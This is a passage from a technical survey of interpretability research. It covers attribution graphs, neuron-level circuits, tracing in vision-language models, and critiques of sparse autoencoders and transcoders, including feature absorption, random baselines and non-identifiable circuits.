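Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is informal because "satisfying" has no fixed definition. They describe their published examples as successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms on those prompts. The examples show that a mechanism can occur, but they don't measure how often it does.

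Tracing can fail when the text is unusual. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Ameisen and colleagues could see that features related to refusal were active, but could not trace what in the request had activated them.

The graph can also miss a decision that depends on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name was unfamiliar. Its "can't answer" features are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people or answers suppress them. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are suppressed, but a graph of active features leaves them out. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing the two prompts. Activating the "known answer"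 features in the prompt about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport.

The same comparison helped explain why the model, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

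### Circuits made of neurons

A graph made of transcoder features always includes error terms, and the transcoder must first be trained. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues avoided both problems by tracing circuits through a model's own neurons.

They ranked the neurons with *RelP*, a form of attribution patching that uses altered gradients:

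RelP(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v, with the gradient from a linearised copy of the model.

The method leaves the forward pass unchanged, so every activation comes from the original model and there are no error terms. On the backward pass, it treats attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants, as attribution graphs do. It also treats part of each MLP's nonlinear function as a constant, which makes the whole calculation linear apart from products of two numbers.

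Each neuron's activation in Llama is a product of two numbers. If they are 2 and 3, gradient × input credits each with 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 12, although the product is only 6. RelP halves the gradient, following a rule from layer-wise relevance propagation, so each number gets 3 and the credits add up to 6. RelP needs one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients used ten in Arora and colleagues' comparison.

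The main experiment tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example was a pair of unfinished sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and the target was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. Harder versions put other nouns between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 pairs and kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs, replacing all other activations of the same kind with their averages.

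About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect circuit faithfulness and completeness, and circuits built from SAE features were no smaller for the same quality. Two changes explain why neurons did so much better than in earlier comparisons:

- Many earlier studies had used the numbers that an MLP adds to the residual stream, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller.
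- With Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP closed the gap.

The connections were harder to reduce. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections for a circuit faithfulness score above 0.8. A diagram with that many connections is too large to read, though a list of 200 neurons may be short enough.

They then repeated the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons with high attributions and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Claude 3.5 Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers already knew these groups when they picked the neurons by hand. Some labels also fitted only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas"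 group responded mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responded mainly to words ending in "un".

The interventions are more convincing. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, usually in the way the group's label suggested. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. A neuron can therefore have a clear and consistent role in a decision without a dictionary to separate its functions.

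Learned dictionaries therefore appear unnecessary for finding a small set of causally important units, at least on tasks like these. Whether they produce clearer explanations is a separate question. The subject–verb experiment compared neurons with SAEs, not with cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoders clearly better than neurons, but they set all weakly active neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues object that the obvious comparison is to keep the same tracing method and use all the neurons.

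Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automatically groups features and describes each group, work that they and Anthropic's researchers had done by hand. Its experiments use neurons, but the procedure doesn't depend on a particular method of tracing circuits.

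## What happens inside a vision-language model between the image and the answer?

The methods for tracing a decision through a language model also work on a vision-language model like LLaVA, but the results are harder to interpret because each image adds hundreds of visual tokens, which don't stand for words. Most experiments so far have tested which tokens carry the information about an object and at which layers that information reaches the answer. The first attribution graphs for a vision-language model date from February 2026.

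### From the object's patches to the answer

LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 visual tokens, one for each patch. The information about an object could be in the tokens at the object's position, or the encoder could have spread it over the whole image. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong et al., 2024) tested this by replacing chosen tokens with a visual token averaged over 50,000 images. The test used only photographs in which the model named an object correctly but failed once noise covered the object, to exclude objects the model could guess from the scene. The table shows how many correct answers became wrong.

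| Tokens replaced (average number) | Describing the image | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's own tokens (13) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object's tokens and their neighbours (33) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest Integrated Gradients attributions (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the information is therefore at or right next to the object's position. The attributions did worse than a simple outline of the object, even with more tokens to choose from, so they missed part of what the model used. Neo and colleagues also replaced "register" tokens, which are background tokens with unusually long vectors that may store a summary of the whole image, but this made little difference.

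Newer models give similar results. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, asked models to list the objects in an image. Replacing an object's tokens reduced the share of objects found from 58% to 19% for LLaVA-1.5 7B and from 83% to 33% for InternVL-3.5 8B. Replacing a similar number of random tokens reduced the share by less than two percentage points.

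To find out when the information reaches the answer, researchers use *attention knockout*, which prevents certain positions from attending to others in chosen layers. Neo and colleagues stopped the last position, where the model predicts its answer, from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours. On 100 questions, this had no effect in layers 1 to 10, but in layers 15 to 24 it reduced performance to 82% of the original level. They concluded that the model extracts object information directly from the visual tokens in its middle to late layers. Blocking this route in every layer still left 67% of the original performance, so much of the information must have reached the answer another way, perhaps through the words of the question.

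Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked more of these routes by stopping every token after the image from attending to the object's tokens, four layers at a time. In LLaVA, blocking did the most damage in the early to middle layers, earlier than in Neo and colleagues' experiment. The earlier depth would make sense if the words of the question collect the information first and the last position reads it from them later, but neither experiment tests that sequence directly. In InternVL-3.5, blocking did the most damage in the middle to late layers. *What's in the Image?* (2024) also found the middle layers critical in LLaVA-1.5 and an earlier InternVL model. The exact depth of the most critical layers depends on the model and on which connections the researchers cut.

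### Losing and rebuilding positions

Some information about the position of visual tokens disappears before the image reaches the language model. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict a visual token's row and column. Accuracy was high in the early layers of the image encoder and low in the last ones, then rose again in the language model, peaking at layer 12 in LLaVA 7B and layer 7 in InternVL. The language model receives the tokens in order, and the four corners of the image remain easy to recognise, which apparently helps it determine where each row ends.

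The models need these positions to locate objects but not to name them. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the visual tokens, LLaVA 7B named objects slightly more often than before, but its score for drawing a box around an object fell from 35% to 2%. When they copied random tokens from an object into the area around it, the predicted box grew to match, even though the copied parts were in the wrong places. They conclude that the object's tokens act as a container, meaning that the model relies on the object's boundaries but not on the order of the tokens inside. LLaVA's box scores hardly changed when they shuffled only the tokens inside the object, which supports this conclusion. The support is much weaker for InternVL, whose score fell from 73% to 38%.

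They also used activation patching to find the attention heads responsible. For each of 50 photographs, they made a second version in which image-editing software had painted over the object. They then copied the output of one head from the run with the object to the run without it, and calculated

mediation fraction = (P_without − P_patched) / (P_without − P_with),

where P is the perplexity of the correct answer, a measure of how unexpected the answer is to the model. If the perplexity is 10 without the object, 2 with it and 6 after patching, the head closes half the gap and scores 0.5. Only a few heads had high scores, mostly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. Of the ten most important heads for naming an object and the ten most important for locating it, only one or two were the same. Disabling the heads for naming also made the boxes worse, which suggests that the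 models identify an object before they locate it.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead adds strong noise to all the visual tokens and then restores one component at a time. This method needs no edited copy of the image, so it works for any question about any image. But unlike a photograph with one object painted over, which still looks like a photograph, the noisy tokens are unlike anything the model was trained on.

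### Too late to help

Inside the language model, visual tokens gradually become more like words. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens, which translates a vector into a list of words. In the best layer for each image, on average about layer 26 of 33, 24% of an object's tokens translated to the object's name. In Qwen2-VL-2B the figure was only 6.5%. Some tokens translated to something more specific than the name, such as "diam", probably the start of "diamond", for a token on a patterned sweater.

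This change may come too late to be fully useful. Models usually count words in a list more accurately than objects in a picture. To find out why, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, built five tasks, each with an image version and a text version. In the counting task, for instance, the model receives either a picture of fruit and cars or the list "car flower banana", and must say how many bananas there are. For each version, the researchers found the smallest circuit of attention heads and neurons with a circuit faithfulness score above 0.8 in each of three models, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

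On average, the two circuits for a task shared 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero where the models processed the picture or the list, 12% at the words of the question, and 38% at the last position. These percentages are corrected for the overlap expected by chance. Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts between the two circuits. Swapping the parts that handle the question or produce the answer hardly lowered the faithfulness score, so different components perform similar functions in those parts. Swapping the parts that handle the picture or the list lowered the score a lot.

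The visual tokens came to resemble the matching text only in the later layers. By then, much of the processing at the positions after the image had already used the earlier, less useful versions. The researchers copied the visual tokens' activations from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue. This closed about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text without any training. So part of the gap arises because information that the encoder did supply becomes usable too late.

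### Training sparse autoencoders on images

Studying heads and layers shows where information travels but not what it is about, so researchers again use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find that out. An SAE for images is trained the same way as one for text, except that each activation comes from an image patch instead of a word, either inside the image encoder or at a visual token in the language model. When researchers look at the images that activate a feature most, they mask the patches where it is inactive.

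Researchers can also train an SAE on visual tokens and words together, with one shared list of features. A feature for "dog" might then respond both to pictures of dogs and to the word, which would help show how an image leads to a word. But researchers need a rule for deciding when a feature represents the same concept in images and text.

*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) proposes a way to identify multimodal features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For each feature, a larger model writes one description based on the five images that activate it most and another based on the five texts that do. CLIP and ALIGN each turn both descriptions into vectors. A feature counts as multimodal if the cosine similarity between its two descriptions is above 0.8 in both models. Of the first 5,000 features,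 2,291 were textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal. The rest had no description that fitted their examples.

The number of multimodal features depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 249 features with both kinds of description, 223 passed at 0.7 and only 23 at 0.9. The procedure may also make the descriptions more alike, because the larger model is given the accompanying question and answer when it describes the images, and the images when it describes the texts. Some features probably do respond to the same concept in images and text, but the experiment leaves their number very uncertain.

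### Borrowing names from text

Instead of finding and naming new features for images, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, reuse features that already have names. Their method, VISTA (May 2026), starts with a language model and an SAE that other researchers have trained on text. It trains only the projector between the image encoder and the language model, with the loss

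L = L_answer + (1/|M|) Σ ‖SAE_ℓ(v_ℓ) − v_ℓ‖², summed over the layers ℓ in M.

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong words. In the second, v_ℓ is a visual token's vector at layer ℓ, and SAE_ℓ(v_ℓ) is its reconstruction from text features. M is the set of layers where this second term applies. Training with both terms teaches the projector to produce visual tokens that the SAEs can accurately reconstruct from text features.

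A description can be wrong even when the reconstruction error is low, since a cat could in principle be reconstructed from features for furniture and weather. Kravets and colleagues therefore took the names of the three most active features at each layer and asked another model whether at least one described something in the image. With the language model Gemma-2-2B and the image encoder DINOv2, the share of matches was about three times as high as with an ordinary projector. With ordinary training, Gemma's visual tokens fit the text features only in the last layers, and those of Llama 3.1 8B never did. The late change towards words that other researchers observed therefore doesn't happen in every model.

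The encoder had a large effect on where the features were active. When a feature's name matched an object in the image, its most active token was inside the object's box 93% of the time with DINOv2, but only 20% with CLIP. The CLIP result may still be consistent with Neo and colleagues' finding that a model with a CLIP encoder held object information at the object's position, because a feature can be most active on a background token while the model relies on the object's own tokens. With CLIP, this percentage was higher for larger language models, so the 20% doesn't apply to every model that uses CLIP.

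To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers edited them. They subtracted the direction for "cat" from the tokens covering a cat, or added the direction for "dog":

v_new = v − β × d_cat, or v_new = v + α × d_dog,

where α and β set the strength. For a photograph of a cat on a couch, adding "dog" made the model describe a dog on the couch. Subtracting "cat" made it describe a person sitting there, perhaps because the model had to make something of the altered tokens. The table gives results for 100 images. A full success changes the object without inventing other details, and a partial success invents some. A language model did the judging.

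| Method | Removal: full | Removal: partial | Replacement: full | Replacement: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 47 | 49 | 59 | 28 |
| Same edits, ordinary projector | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| SAE on CLIP patches | 5 | 55 | 34 | 31 |
| SAE on CLIP's whole-image vector | 11 | 84 | 8 | 49 |

The second row is the most informative comparison, because it uses the same encoder, language model and edits. It shows that the text directions work on visual tokens because of the extra penalty. It also shows that, although VISTA produces a new model that is easier to explain, the names it provides don't carry over to the visual tokens of a model with an ordinary projector. With the penalty, Gemma-2-2B generally did slightly worse on standard benchmarks, while Llama 3.1 8B did better on most of them.

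### Asking the model what it sees

Features in an existing image encoder need to be named. Descriptions based on the images that most activate a feature can describe the wrong part of those images. If a feature responds to branches, and most photographs of branches also contain birds, the description may mention only the birds.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoid these photographs altogether. Their method, published in March 2026, gives a vision-language model a plain white image and adds one feature's direction to every position in a middle layer of the encoder:

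h_new = h + α × dᵢ.

The model then describes the blank image, so the content of the description has to come from the added feature or from the model's own tendencies. Random directions of the same length gave much worse descriptions, so those tendencies alone don't explain the results. In one case, the usual method produced a description of a bird on a branch among blossoms, while steering produced one of thin, tangled branches with dark berries.

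To score the descriptions, the researchers generated images from them and checked whether these activated the feature more than random photographs did. For Gemma 3's encoder, they did so 68% of the time with steering and 79% with the better version of the usual method. Combining the two, by adding the feature while the model processes the images that activate it most, raised this to 84%. Steering improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

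Steering on its own is therefore less accurate on average but makes different mistakes. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 features on which the two methods scored very differently. The usual method, with heat maps over the images, named an animal for 125 features that steering had described as background. The combined method still did so for 116, so the problem remains despite its better average score. Steering also adds the feature to every position of a blank image, which is an unusual input, so the model's description may not match how it uses the feature in a real photograph.

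### From a picture of Mars to the word "Mars"

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) drew the first attribution graphs for a vision-language model. They trained a separate transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B's language model, using text, captioned images and questions about images. They built the graphs in the same way as for text, except that each graph begins with the visual tokens as well as the words of the prompt.

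For a photograph of Mars followed by "This is the planet", the graph shows this path:

1. The visual tokens activate features for the appearance of planets in general.
2. These activate more specific visual features for Mars.
3. The visual features lead to a feature that responds both to pictures of Mars and to the word.
4. This feature contributes most to the answer "Mars".

The planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the photograph contained neither. In the graphs Yang and colleagues studied, features that combined appearance and meaning generally emerged only from about layer 20.

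To test the path, Yang and colleagues traced the same prompt with a photograph of Earth and noted the visual features for Earth. They then returned to the photograph of Mars, suppressed its visual features in the middle layers and activated those for Earth. The later features changed to ones related to Earth, and so did the answer. This test is the visual equivalent of replacing Texas with California in the Dallas prompt, but the evidence is weaker because they ran it in the copy with transcoders in place of the MLPs, whereas Lindsey and colleagues changed features in the original language model. The result confirms how the copy works, but the original may reach the answer differently.

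The graph also shows only roughly where in the image a path starts, because each visual token corresponds only loosely to one part of the image. Yang and colleagues used the encoder's attention maps to estimate which region a token represents, but they report that the maps sometimes miss the relevant area.

Another graph traces a mistake in which the model said that a hand with six fingers had five. The graph contained a direct path from the visual tokens, through features for the appearance of a hand and the number five, to the answer. Nothing in it represented six objects, although another graph contained a feature for groups of three. The model seems to have relied on the usual number of fingers on a hand rather than counting those in the image. Yang and colleagues suspect that the encoder never passed on information about the sixth finger, but the graph can't establish this, since the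 transcoders may lack a feature for six.

Computing one of these graphs takes about 20 minutes on an H100 chip, and finding out what its roughly 1,000 features respond to takes another 20 hours of chip time. People then group the features by hand. Many of the visual features are near-duplicates, probably because each layer has its own transcoder.

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders and SAEs on the same model and used each to find the ten visual tokens that contributed most to a word in a caption. In their examples, removing the tokens chosen with transcoders lowered the word's probability more than removing those chosen with SAEs. As a control, they paired questions like "What is 20 + 30?" with unrelated photographs, and removing the top-ranked tokens had almost no effect. If the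 answer doesn't depend on the photograph, removing any visual tokens should have no effect, even if a method ranks them badly, so this result is weak support for their interpretation that the method responds only to real visual evidence. Their graphs for these questions support it better, because they contain hardly any connections from the image to the answer.

They also tested whether the shape of a graph can be used to detect invented answers. A simple classifier using five measures, such as how far apart the connected tokens are, rated a randomly chosen invented answer as more likely to be invented than a correct one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This signal is weak and the test used only 150 answers, so the classifier is not yet a usable detector.

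### Do vision features have clear meanings?

In a shared SAE, features often have a clearer meaning in text than in images. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained one on words and visual tokens from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They scored each feature's monosemanticity, which is higher when the inputs that activate the feature resemble one another. At layer 15, the score averaged 0.87 for text and 0.49 for images, although resemblance may not be on quite the same scale for the two. One image feature for a park bench also responded to the grass, and others covered only scattered pieces of an object.

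Liao and colleagues think this happens because an ordinary SAE treats every patch separately. They group neighbouring patches that attend to one another, then add two training penalties, one encouraging a feature to cover a whole group and the other encouraging different groups to use different features. At layer 15, the overlap between features and coherent image regions rose from 0.52 to 0.59. Some improvement was likely, because this measure is close to what the penalties encourage. The monosemanticity scores, which are more independent of the penalties, rose by an average of 2.4%. The penalties apply only to images, but the features also became slightly clearer in text.

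Damianos and colleagues found that only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer responded to a single token, while about half responded to between 21 and 100 different tokens. They conclude that the features are not monosemantic. Requiring a feature to respond to only one token is too strict, since a clear feature for dogs should respond to "dog", "dogs" and "puppy". But 45 features responded to all 2,413 tokens in the test, so they can hardly represent any particular concept.

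In September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues published the broadest test so far, in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They adapted OpenAI's method for scoring descriptions of neurons, dividing each image into 16 squares and having a model caption every square. A language model read the captions for five images that strongly activated a feature and guessed the concept. It then used this guess to predict the feature's activation in each square of ten other images. The score was again the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

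The test covered 27 combinations of SAE type, image encoder and dataset. The SAEs reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variance in the activations, but their average scores on the test ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. These scores hardly correlated with the monosemanticity score or with other common measures of interpretability. An SAE can therefore score well on one measure and poorly on another, so a claim that vision features are interpretable means little unless the measure is specified.

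This is less certain evidence about the features themselves. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that the captions leave out visual details, so a clear feature can get a low score. They compared the language model's scores with those of 16 people for two features, "branches" and "water". Across 14 images, the correlation was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Many of the SAEs were also far from sparse. By the paper's measure, about half the features were active at once in the simplest type, a fifth in the second and less than 1% in the third. The third type scored between 0.28 and 0.43, higher than the roughly 0.15 that an earlier study reported for text features using a similar test.

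Interventions also offer some support for vision features, and they don't depend on anyone's description of the top images. VISTA's edits changed the intended object in most of the test photographs, and swapping the features for Mars and Earth changed the answer. But the researchers chose these features because they had a recognisable meaning. The experiments therefore show that some vision features are both understandable and able to change an answer, whereas Chiaburu and colleagues' scores are averages over a hundred or more features at a time.

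## Do internal features and circuits reflect the model's own computation?

Experiments like the one that replaced Texas with California show that changing some internal features changes a model's answer in the way their labels suggest, but they don't establish that the model itself computes with those features. Many features come from a dictionary (an SAE or a transcoder), which is a second network. It may leave out something the model uses or describe a computation the model doesn't perform. Even a circuit made of the model's own neurons may be only one of many that pass the same tests.

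### The part a dictionary leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. Researchers usually measure how close it comes with

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̂ is the reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always returns the average scores 0. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. One that used about 160 features at a time scored 0.85, so it missed 15% of the variance.

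To find out how much the missing part matters, researchers put the reconstruction into the model in place of the original activation and measure the loss. Papers often report the result as

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model),

where L_model is the loss of the original model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is the loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.3 and 12, the SAE recovers 97% of the loss. But setting a whole layer of the residual stream to zero ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison.

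Bushnaq argues that this way of reporting hides the damage, and estimated that inserting one SAE degrades a model as much as cutting its training compute by at least nine-tenths. Improving a model gets harder as its loss falls, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. A circuit of SAE features also needs SAEs at several layers, which may degrade the model further. Nanda replied that he agreed with the general point but warned that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute.

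SAE reconstruction errors also change the model's predictions more than their size suggests. In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 with random vectors that were equally far from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions roughly two to four times as much. The SAEs may have missed something important, or random errors may be unusually harmless.

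Defenders of feature dictionaries reply that an incomplete description can still be useful if it shows where it is incomplete. Attribution graphs do this with error terms, which show how much of an answer the features do not explain.

### Features that split or absorb one another

The features in a dictionary depend on its size. In a smaller dictionary for their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, they found three: one responded mainly to the letters, one mainly to the digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They called this *feature splitting*.

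Splitting can be informative, since few people would have thought to look for the third feature. But it also makes a feature's attribution depend on a researcher's choice. If one base64 feature accounts for 6% of the influence on an answer, three narrower ones might account for 2% each, and pruning the graph might remove all three.

*Feature absorption* is more misleading. Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 after studying features for the first letter of a word. Suppose the model represents the token "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum needs one activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both give the same reconstruction, so training favours the single feature.

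The SAE can then have a feature that responds to most words starting with S but is inactive for "short". Its strongest examples all fit the label "starts with S", so they don't reveal the exception. If the model used the first letter of "short" to answer a spelling question, a circuit would attribute the answer to the feature for the word "short" instead of the "starts with S" feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not remove it.

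Even two SAEs of the same size can learn different features. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. The SAEs shared only about 30% of their features. A feature found in only one SAE may still correspond to something in the model, but finding it there is weak evidence that the model uses it as a unit.

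Later designs reduce absorption. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries of different sizes, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself. The smallest has no narrow features to take over the exceptions, so its broad features have to cover them. But when Korznikov and colleagues tested the design on artificial data with known features, it missed some of the most common features, although it found more of the moderately common ones.

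### The right output from a different mechanism

Training doesn't require a transcoder to compute the MLP's output the same way the MLP does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Anthropic, July 2025) gives a simple case where the two mechanisms differ.

The layer in the toy model computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

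One neuron handles positive values and the other handles negative ones. If the training data contains only varied inputs that are mostly zero, a transcoder can learn the same two features. But if one combination of inputs keeps recurring, the transcoder can learn a feature that detects the whole combination and outputs the memorised answer.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the recurring input is (1, 1, 1). A transcoder that copied the layer's mechanism would need three features with an activation of 1 each to output (1, 1, 1), for a penalty of 3λ. A single feature for the combination would produce the same output with an activation of √3, for a penalty of about 1.73λ.

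The difference appears when the input changes slightly. If the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, only the first output of the real layer rises. A memorised feature that responds to the sum of the inputs would raise all three outputs to 1.1. An attribution graph would therefore connect every input to every output, even though the real layer performs three separate calculations.

The Anthropic researchers suggest training the transcoder to match both the layer's output and its Jacobian, the table of gradients. At (1, 1, 1), the real layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorised feature's Jacobian has ones everywhere, so penalising the mismatch discourages the shortcut. For a large MLP, the full table has millions of entries, so the comparison takes a lot of compute.

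Ordinary text contains many recurring phrases, so real transcoders have many opportunities to memorise, but we can't estimate from the toy model how often they do. Researchers can check individual steps directly by changing features in the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Dallas prompt. California features taken from a different prompt made the model output "Sacramento", which would have been surprising if "Texas" had been only a memorised part of the phrase about Dallas.

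### Features from random networks and random directions

If an SAE finds features that a model learned in training, it should find much less in an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs scored similarly on reconstruction and on how well automatically written descriptions predicted their features' activations.

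Trained and random networks may still contain different features. A random network produces similar activations for similar inputs, so an SAE can find a feature for a single word, and a short description of that feature will predict its activation well. Such a feature can score as high on the usual measure as one for an abstract idea. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routine comparisons with random networks and separate measures of how abstract the features are.

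Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained three restricted versions:

- The first had random feature directions that stayed fixed, so training could change only when each feature was active and how strongly.
- The second also started with random directions, but each could move as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.
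- The third had a fixed random encoder, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature.

The paper's headline results compare fully trained SAEs with these restricted ones.

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

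In the last test, the researchers transferred some of the feature activations for one city to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris. A successful edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French.

The close results come mainly from the second version, in which training still had a lot of room to find useful directions. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, while two random directions in this layer of Gemma typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions stayed completely random, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training the directions made a clear difference on these two tests.

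In one comparison on the concept test, the fully trained SAE and the one with fixed random directions both scored 0.70. The test picks the best feature for each concept from tens of thousands, so some feature is likely to match by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and say that any new SAE should clearly beat the restricted versions. They did not test transcoders or claim that the results apply to them.

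The results also affect how to read the scores of other methods. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model trained so that only a few neurons are active at once, which removes the need for a dictionary. Descriptions of its neurons were 86.6% accurate at telling texts that activated a neuron from texts that didn't. Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs scored about the same on a similar test, so the score is informative mainly in comparison with an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. That model's neurons scored only 60.5%, where guessing would score 50%.

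### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass every test a researcher chose. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available evidence allows only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether circuits are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates:

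- (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)
- (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁)

The two formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. A mechanistic explanation should identify which steps the network takes and which neurons carry them out.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, then ran every possible part of it on its own. They found that 85 of these parts, or circuits, computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates that matched their activations, and found an average of 536.

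More than one label can fit all the data on a single neuron because its activation can take values between off and on. Suppose the activation is 0 when neither of two inputs is true, 0.5 when one is, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts 0.5 as "on", and AND if they count it as "off".

The researchers also started with two candidate formulas and looked for neurons that carried out their steps. They used activation patching to check whether the output changed as the formula predicted. For both formulas, they found places in the network where the predictions held perfectly, 159 in total.

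Making the network larger increased the ambiguity. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network to compute several functions reduced the number, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably exaggerate the number of truly different explanations. The search covered every part of the network, so some circuits may differ only by a harmless extra connection. It also tested whether each circuit could produce the output, but not whether the rest of the network could produce it too. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in larger models should show why.

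*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even simpler case. A network copies an input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs A OR B. Either neuron reproduces the output when the other is set to zero. The table shows what each possible circuit gets right.

| Circuit | Reproduces the normal output | Predicts the effect of forcing A on | Predicts the effect of forcing B on |
|---|---|---|---|
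| A only | Yes | Yes | No |
| B only | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally small. Forcing each neuron on while X is off identifies the full circuit. The circuit completeness score would also show that a one-neuron circuit is incomplete. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

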